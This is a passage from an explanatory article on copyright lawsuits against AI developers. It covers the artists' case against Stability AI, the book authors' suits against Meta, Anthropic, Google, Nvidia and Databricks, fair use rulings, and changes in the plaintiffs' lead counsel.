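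Two claims for breach of contract remain before Tigar. Unlike claims under section 1202, they carry no fixed minimum payment, and coders who gave their code away for free may struggle to show how much money the missing credit cost them. A day after the ruling, the AI developer Anthropic cited it in a separate case against music publishers who had brought their own CMI claim over song lyrics, according to PayAuthors' *Anthropic tells Judge Lee the Ninth Circuit's Doe v. GitHub ruling supports* (2026).

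### The artists' case

Butterick and the Saveri firm filed *Andersen v. Stability AI* in January 2023 for three artists, Sarah Andersen, Kelly McKernan and Karla Ortiz. The defendants were Stability AI, which released the image generator Stable Diffusion; its competitor Midjourney; and DeviantArt, a website where artists post their work. The plaintiffs later added Runway, another developer. McKernan, a painter in Nashville who designs book covers, had seen AI images that looked like their own work and then found their portfolio through "Have I Been Trained?", a website for searching the pictures in AI training data.

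Unlike the coders, the artists claimed copyright infringement, which they argued happened at three points. They said that Stability copied billions of images by downloading them to train Stable Diffusion, and that the finished model was itself an infringing copy because it held the images in compressed form. They also argued that the pictures it generated for users were derivative works, meaning new works based on existing ones.

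The claim about training applies to whoever made the training copies. If the model is also a copy, a company could infringe by distributing it, even if another company trained it. If every output is a derivative work, every picture the model makes infringes, including pictures that don't resemble any of the artists' work.

Judge William Orrick ruled on the first complaint on 30 October 2023. *Artist's Copyright Claim against Stability AI Moves Forward*, an analysis by the law firm Fenwick, calls him the first federal judge to rule on a challenge to such claims. He let the claim against Stability over training proceed. Andersen could not know exactly which of her pictures the company had used, but Orrick accepted her search results on "Have I Been Trained?" as enough at that stage, according to Loeb & Loeb's *Andersen v. Stability AI Ltd* (2023). He doubted that all the outputs infringed merely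 because the training images were copyrighted. He dismissed the claims about copyright management information and the theory that the model was a derivative work, but let the artists rewrite their complaint, as the lawyer Barry Sookman (2024) explained.

The lawyers added examples of AI images that they said resembled the artists' work, and explained in more detail how the model might store pictures. On 12 August 2024 Orrick let the claim about compressed copies go forward. He also allowed a claim that Stability had induced infringement by giving the model to others. According to JIPEL, a New York University law journal, he noted a statement by Stability's chief executive that the company had shrunk its 100,000 gigabytes of pictures to a two-gigabyte file, from which it could "recreate" each one.

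The statement helped the artists, but it cannot be literally true. If the training data contained two billion images, a two-gigabyte file would have room for about one byte per image, far too little to store a picture. The model could still hold recognisable copies of some images, especially ones that appeared many times in the data. Orrick did not have to decide how many when ruling on a motion to dismiss.

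The number may matter when the artists ask for class certification. Stability copied every training image in the same way, so the whole class shares the question of whether that copying was lawful. But the court may have to decide artist by artist whether the model can reproduce a particular artist's work.

In August, Orrick dismissed the CMI claim with prejudice, so the artists could not rewrite it again. His reason was that none of Stability's output was identical to their pictures. Loeb & Loeb's *Andersen v. Stability* (2024) summarises his reasoning that leaving a name off a different work does not remove it from the original. The Ninth Circuit took much the same view two years later in the coders' case.

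The case has moved slowly since then. In August 2025 Orrick upheld an order that kept the companies' most confidential material from Dr Zhao, an academic the artists had planned to use as an expert. Zhao had released tools meant to disrupt the companies' products, and the court treated him as a competitor. Orrick (2025) said in *Andersen v. Stability AI Ltd* that Zhao could still testify and that the artists could ask for more time if they needed other experts.

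In February 2026 Orrick moved the summary judgment hearing from November 2026 to February 2027. On 28 September he extended the schedule again, over Stability's opposition. The opening expert reports are now due on 8 December 2026, and the hearing on class certification and summary judgment is set for 29 September 2027, more than four and a half years after the suit began. Orrick wrote that he did not expect to grant further delays, according to PayAuthors' *Judge Orrick pushes the class certification and summary judgment hearing* (2026). There is no trial date. The artists' side requested both extensions, although Saveri has blamed judges for the length of class actions.

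The copyright claims against all four companies remain, along with claims against Midjourney under the Lanham Act, the federal trademark law. No court has yet decided whether the training was lawful or whether the artists can represent a class.

### Objections from open source

Some of the sharpest critics of the Copilot suit agreed that Copilot broke open-source licences. The Software Freedom Conservancy, a charity that supports free and open-source software, had been working on the problem for 18 months when the coders sued. The day after the filing, it confirmed in *On the filing of the Class Action Law Suit over GitHub's Copilot* (2022) that the coders' lawyers had consulted it, and said the lawyers had told it their clients wanted to move quickly. It asked the coders to endorse its principle that people who enforce open-source licences should never put financial gain first.

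The Conservancy was especially concerned about copyleft licences such as the GPL. A programmer who distributes an adapted version of copyleft code must share it on the same terms, so that later users get the same rights. If GitHub paid the programmers damages but carried on as before, their code could still end up in closed products. The Conservancy warned that a victory could be a loss for open-source licensing if it failed to correct GitHub's behaviour. It took no position on the legal claims.

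Bradley Kuhn of the Conservancy was blunter. He told Bloomberg Law that the lawyers had discussed making the group a named plaintiff, but the talks collapsed because the lawyers cared more about getting money for programmers than about changing the system. Butterick declined to address this, so only Kuhn's account is public. Even if Kuhn is wrong about these talks, his concern is reasonable for any firm that works on contingency, because a court order to change Copilot would bring in no money to share.

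Other critics feared that a ruling for the coders would reach too far. In an EFF post, *Victory! Appeals Court Rejects Expansive New Copyright Claim*, Joe Mullin (2026) welcomed the Ninth Circuit's ruling as a win for programmers and internet users. CCIA had warned that a broad reading of section 1202(b) would expose both AI developers and individuals who create or adapt digital content to liability. Open-source programmers adapt one another's code all the time, so they could have been among the people sued. The requirement to prove intent and knowledge would have protected many of them, though perhaps only after an expensive lawsuit.

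Butterick also rejects the charge that he is a Luddite. He says he and his clients do not oppose AI as a technology, and he has used AI techniques himself to program page layouts. He objects to companies that take creative work without paying for it. He argues that if they continue, artists will lose their living, AI developers will have less new material to train on, and the products will get worse. This argument applies better to painters like McKernan, who sell their work, than to open-source coders, who gave theirs away and asked for credit.

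## The book authors' suits and the change of lead lawyers

In the summer of 2023, Butterick and the Saveri firm began suing AI developers on behalf of writers. The first cases, against OpenAI and Meta, concerned large language models, the programs behind chatbots, which learn to write by analysing huge amounts of text. To help publicise them, Butterick recruited a high school friend, the comedian Sarah Silverman, as a plaintiff, according to Bloomberg Law. The authors claim that the companies copied their books without permission, often from shadow libraries, websites that distribute pirated books and articles. These are the firm's main suits for writers:

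| Defendant and case | Filed | Saveri firm's role | Latest status |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (*Tremblay*, *Silverman*) | June and July 2023 | Original counsel; Boies Schiller appears to have taken the lead by spring 2025 | Part of a combined case in New York |
| Meta (*Kadrey*) | July 2023 | Lead counsel until late 2024 | Meta won on training; hearing on the piracy claims due in February 2027 |
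| Nvidia (*Nazemian*) | March 2024 | Original counsel; the judge appointed no lead | Most claims survived in May 2026; class certification hearing due in August 2027 |
| Databricks and Mosaic ML (*O'Nan*) | March 2024 | Interim lead counsel | Survived a motion to dismiss in April 2026 |
| Google (*In re Google Generative AI*) | April 2024, later merged with a 2023 case | Interim co-lead counsel | No ruling on class certification by early December 2026 |
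| OpenAI and Microsoft (*Denial*) | Mid-2025 | Original counsel | Part of the combined case in New York |
| Apple (*Martinez-Conde*) | October 2025 | Original counsel | Pending in August 2026 alongside a similar case, *Hendrix* |

### The Meta case changes hands

*Kadrey v. Meta* went furthest and caused the firm the most trouble. The firm filed it on 7 July 2023, and it went to Judge Vince Chhabria in San Francisco. The complaint's broadest theory, similar to the artists' claim against Stability AI, was that Meta's Llama models and every answer they gave infringed the authors' books because Meta had trained the models on them.

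At a hearing that November, Chhabria told Saveri that his own head "explodes trying to understand that". On 20 November he dismissed every claim except the one that Meta had infringed by copying the books to train Llama. That claim survived because Meta had not asked him to dismiss it, according to PayAuthors' *Kadrey v. Meta, 2023* (2026). Chhabria let the authors try again with the dismissed claims, but from then on the case was mainly about whether the training copies were fair use.

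In September 2024 Chhabria told the Saveri firm, then lead counsel, that he would not certify the authors' suit as a class action unless a new group of lawyers took over, according to the Daily Journal's *Judge allows Meta to amend copyright claim but has biting criticism* (2026). Boies Schiller Flexner became lead counsel. The Saveri firm stayed on the team, which by June 2025 also included Lieff Cabraser and several other firms.

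The new lead lawyers had about three months before evidence gathering ended on 13 December 2024. In November the authors asked to add claims that Meta had used BitTorrent, a file-sharing system, to take books from the shadow library LibGen and had passed copies to other users. Chhabria agreed in January 2025. He found no undue delay because an earlier reference to torrenting in the case had indicated that Meta was not doing it, according to PayAuthors' *Judge lets authors amend their complaint against Meta to add claims tied* (2026).

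### The fair use ruling

On 25 June 2025 Chhabria ruled for Meta on training. Fair use depends on four factors: the purpose of the copying, the nature of the work, the amount copied and the effect on the market for the work. Chhabria wrote in *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2025) that the purpose favoured Meta because a program that drafts emails or writes code serves a very different purpose from a novel. The nature of the work favoured the authors because their books were highly creative. The amount copied favoured Meta, even though it had copied whole books, because a model learns better from a whole book than from part of one and Llama could not reproduce any meaningful amount of the text.

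The fourth factor, which Chhabria considered the most important, decided the case. The authors argued that Llama could repeat snippets of their books and that Meta had deprived them of licence fees for training. Chhabria called both arguments "clear losers". The snippets were too short to matter, and the fee argument was circular, because any copyright owner loses a fee if the court assumes the owner was entitled to charge for the disputed use.

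Chhabria thought a third argument, market dilution, could have won. On this theory, AI output harms authors by flooding the market with competing works, even if it copies none of their writing. He gave the example of a model trained on copyrighted biographies that can produce endless new ones. Readers might still buy Robert Caro's *Master of the Senate*, but lesser-known biographies of Lyndon Johnson would lose sales, and fewer people would write them. He expected that training on protected works without permission would be illegal in most cases.

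But the authors in *Kadrey* gave the argument little more than "lip service" and offered no evidence for it. An economist, for example, might have tried to show that a spy novelist who sells 10,000 books a year had lost 2,000 of those sales to AI-written thrillers, or soon would, and that Meta's models had written a good share of those thrillers. The argument may have been harder to prove because most of the thirteen authors were famous novelists, and Chhabria expected ordinary romances and spy novels to suffer more than classics.

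The authors lost even though Meta had the burden of proving fair use. Chhabria acknowledged that burden, but he would not infer that Llama had harmed the market for their books when they had presented no evidence of it.

In a set of slides, University of Utah law professor Contreras (2026) attributes the result to "poor lawyering". The Saveri firm and Boies Schiller probably share the responsibility, because the Saveri firm led the case for about 14 of the 17 months allowed for gathering evidence and Boies Schiller led it during summary judgment.

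Better evidence might not have persuaded another judge. Two days earlier, Judge William Alsup of the same court had rejected the dilution theory in *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a suit by other authors. He compared training a model to teaching schoolchildren to write, which could also produce many competing works. Chhabria replied that a single person could use a model to produce countless books with a tiny fraction of the effort.

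The ruling bound only the thirteen authors. Meta had agreed to let Chhabria decide their claims before considering a class. This gave Meta a chance to win without paying for an inquiry into the whole class, but other authors would still be free to sue if it won.

### The torrenting claims and the criticism of Boies Schiller

The claims about BitTorrent remained. People who download a file through BitTorrent usually upload pieces of it to other users at the same time, and the authors had claimed that Meta infringed by distributing their books in this way. In late 2025 they asked to add a claim of contributory infringement, meaning that Meta had helped the other users to infringe. The new claim mattered because Meta might have a defence to the first one based on how torrenting works, for instance that one downloader may send another only fragments of a book.

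Chhabria allowed the new claim on 25 March 2026, but he spent much of the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motion for Leave to File Fourth Amended Complaint* (2026) criticising the authors' lawyers. The lawyers could have added the claim in November 2024, because it relied on the same facts as the distribution claim. He suspected they had thought of it only after seeing it in the publisher Entrepreneur Media's separate suit against Meta.

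The lawyers said that Meta had only recently produced the most important evidence about its torrenting. Chhabria called this "doubletalk" because, if they had lacked the evidence for the new claim in 2024, they would have lacked it for the distribution claim too. He said they should have admitted missing an issue in a new kind of case. He also accused them of making false statements about when Meta had disclosed its fair use defence.

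He criticized Boies Schiller most sharply, naming it twice. He wrote that counsel had tried to distract from its mistakes by "bashing Meta" throughout the case, and "particularly" since Boies Schiller took the lead. "Throughout" includes the period when the Saveri firm led the case, but he did not name that firm.

Chhabria allowed the plaintiffs to add the contributory infringement claim to protect other authors. If he certified a class for the distribution claim alone and Meta won at trial, the class members might lose the right to bring the contributory claim later. Meta also had to answer the same claim from Entrepreneur Media, so allowing it here did little harm.

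The lawyers' complaints about late evidence had some basis, but did not excuse the missing claim. Meta admitted in early 2025 that it had held back relevant documents until after the deadline, and Chhabria gave the authors extra discovery. On 11 September 2026, Magistrate Judge Thomas Hixson ordered Meta to hand over logs of the commands its staff had typed on the servers used for torrenting, as Van der Sar reported in *Rightsholders Can't Use OpenAI and Anthropic to Dismantle Meta's Seeding Defense*.

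Meta now argues that any uploading was also fair use, because BitTorrent uploads by design and was the only way to download the shadow library Anna's Archive in bulk. But a Meta engineer had written a script to stop uploads after a download finished, though apparently not during it, so Meta could probably have avoided at least some of the uploading.

On 8 June 2026 the authors asked Chhabria to let them immediately appeal part of his 2025 ruling. They wanted the Ninth Circuit to decide whether downloading books from a shadow library can be fair use because the company later trains AI on them. They did not challenge his finding that they had no evidence of dilution, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Kadrey asks Judge Chhabria to certify for interlocutory appeal to 9th Circuit* (2026). Meta objected that the question was not novel enough for an early appeal.

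On 8 July, Chhabria denied the book authors' motion to seek an interlocutory appeal. He conceded that the question was difficult and that Alsup's opinion "makes a good point". But he expected a final judgment soon in at least one of the Meta cases, which would let the appeals court consider all the issues as a "tidy package" (quoted in ChatGPT Is Eating the World, *Judge Chhabria denies Kadrey book authors' motion to seek an interlocutory appeal*, 2026).

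Under the schedule in the parties' *Joint Case Management Statement* (2026), the authors' first summary judgment brief is due on 11 December 2026, and the hearing is on 25 February 2027. The authors can begin discovery about the class only if their claims survive summary judgment. Entrepreneur Media will probably reach a jury first, because Chhabria has set its trial for 3 May 2027, according to PayAuthors' *Judge Chhabria moves the first Meta book-piracy trial up to May 3* (2026).

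### Why the Anthropic case paid first

*Bartz v. Anthropic* began more than a year after *Kadrey*, but its lawyers had already won class certification and a settlement. Lieff Cabraser, Saveri's old firm, led the case with Susman Godfrey, another large plaintiffs' firm. In June 2025, Judge Alsup ruled that Anthropic's training was fair use but that building a permanent library of pirated books was not. He then certified a class for the piracy claims.

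JURIST's *US federal judge certifies class action against Anthropic over AI training piracy* reports that Anthropic had downloaded about five million books from LibGen and two million from PiLiMi, another shadow library. Judge Alsup wrote in the Northern District of California's *Order on Class Certification* that proving the wrong for all class members at once would be "straightforward".

A piracy claim suits a class action because the company took all the books in much the same way. The lawyers can compare a list of the downloaded files with copyright records to identify the owner of each book. A training claim is harder to handle as a class action because the court may have to consider the market for each book. Competing AI-written books could ruin a little-known spy novelist without affecting a famous memoirist. Chhabria said in March 2026 that market harm would often make training claims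 individual.

Alsup refused to certify a class for pirated collections whose files had too little information to identify the books easily, according to Duane Morris' *Gen AI class action key decisions trends 2025* (2025). One such collection, Books3, was part of The Pile, the dataset at the centre of the original complaint against Nvidia, so the authors in that case may have more trouble getting a class certified than those in *Bartz* did.

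Class certification put Anthropic under great pressure to settle. A court can award up to $150,000 for each wilfully infringed work, so damages for even 100,000 books could reach $15 billion. Anthropic settled for $1.5 billion. A judge gave final approval in July 2026 and set aside about $101.5 million for the lawyers, according to Law360's *Anthropic's $1.5B Copyright Deal With Authors Gets Final OK*. The fee was about 7% of the settlement, half the usual share in antitrust settlements of $1 billion or more.

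The lawyers' work does not fully explain the difference between *Bartz* and *Kadrey*. The authors in *Kadrey* also complained about pirated downloads, but Chhabria treated downloading as a step towards training and therefore as fair use. The same claim before Alsup in *Bartz* led to a $1.5 billion settlement, and Chhabria later admitted that Alsup had a point.

### The fight over a class against Google

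The Saveri firm still helps lead the case against Google, which covers visual artists as well as authors. The plaintiffs first proposed a "fail-safe" class, one whose members belong to it only if they win. If a class includes everyone whose copyright Google infringed, and a jury finds no infringement, the class is empty and the verdict binds nobody.

Judge Eumi Lee struck out that definition in April 2025, according to *Judge Lee strikes fail safe class allegations v. Google in AI lawsuit* (2025), a post on the blog ChatGPT Is Eating the World. She explained that the plaintiffs could fix it by defining the class as people in the United States who owned the copyright in works that Google used for training. The blog reported that Lee also rebuked the plaintiffs' side for slow discovery about the class, but it did not name a firm.

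The plaintiffs requested class certification on 15 October 2025. Google asked for sanctions the next month because the request contained two new class definitions and three new subclasses. Google called this "class-litigation-by-ambush", according to Bloomberg Law's *Google Asks to Strike Class Allegations from AI Copyright Suit* (2025).

At the hearing on 20 February 2026, Lee questioned whether it was practical to group the claims of potentially thousands of authors and artists. One obstacle was the broad licences Google already holds for content across its services, Bloomberg Law reported in *Google's Vast Copyright Licenses Could Complicate AI Class Suit* (2026). If some class members had already given Google permission to use their work, Lee might have to examine the licences one by one. She paused discovery until she made a decision, and had not ruled by early December 2026.

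Seven textbook authors asked in September 2026 to join the case and lead their own subclass. The lead lawyers replied that the proposed class already covered them and that no one had shown a conflict of interest. Google called the request "too little, too late". Lee will hear it on 6 January 2027, according to PayAuthors' *Both Google and the authors' and artists' lead counsel oppose textbook authors'* (2026).

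### Who controls the other cases

Judges can choose whether to appoint interim lead counsel. In the case against Databricks and its subsidiary Mosaic ML, Judge Charles Breyer appointed Saveri after no one opposed the request and put two other firms on an executive committee, according to the blog ChatGPT Is Eating the World. In the Nvidia case, Judge Jon Tigar turned down a request by Saveri and others because they had not shown that interim leads were needed. The firms in that case had to agree among themselves how to divide the work.

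Susman Godfrey joined both cases, and Lieff Cabraser had joined the Databricks case by March 2025. In the Nvidia case, Susman Godfrey rewrote the complaint and argued against the motion to dismiss. Tigar let most of the claims proceed in May 2026, including claims about Nvidia models that the authors could not yet identify, according to Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia Fails to Escape Authors' AI Class Action Copyright Claims* (2026).

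Breyer had earlier dismissed the copyright claims against Databricks. The authors then presented evidence from discovery, and he let the case continue in April 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *Databricks Fails to Shake Authors' AI Training Copyright Lawsuit* (2026).

Boies Schiller joined the Saveri firm in the OpenAI case in late 2024, soon after the change of lead in the Meta case. By the following spring, Boies Schiller appeared to have taken the lead in the OpenAI case too, according to the site ChatGPT Is Eating the World. The case then moved to New York, where Judge Sidney Stein is handling similar suits from around the country together. *Denial v. OpenAI* joined them there, according to the site's *Status of all 51 copyright lawsuits v. AI* (2025). In *Denial*, the Saveri firm drew on its antitrust experience and added a conspiracy claim under the Sherman Act, the main federal antitrust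 law. Such a claim requires proof that separate companies agreed to restrain competition.

These firms may have joined because the Saveri firm could not handle the cases alone. The evidence for this is strong in the Meta case, because Chhabria made new leadership a condition of certifying a class. The timing in the OpenAI case also suggests this, though Boies Schiller may have joined for other reasons.

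The firms may also have been sharing costs and risks, as the Saveri firm had done in the technology workers' and fighters' cases. By late 2025 the Saveri firm, which had only 28 attorneys, had sued about a dozen companies over AI. Sharing costs and risks is the more likely explanation for the Databricks case, where Breyer put Saveri in charge before the larger firms arrived. It also fits the Nvidia case, where Tigar refused to appoint any interim lead.
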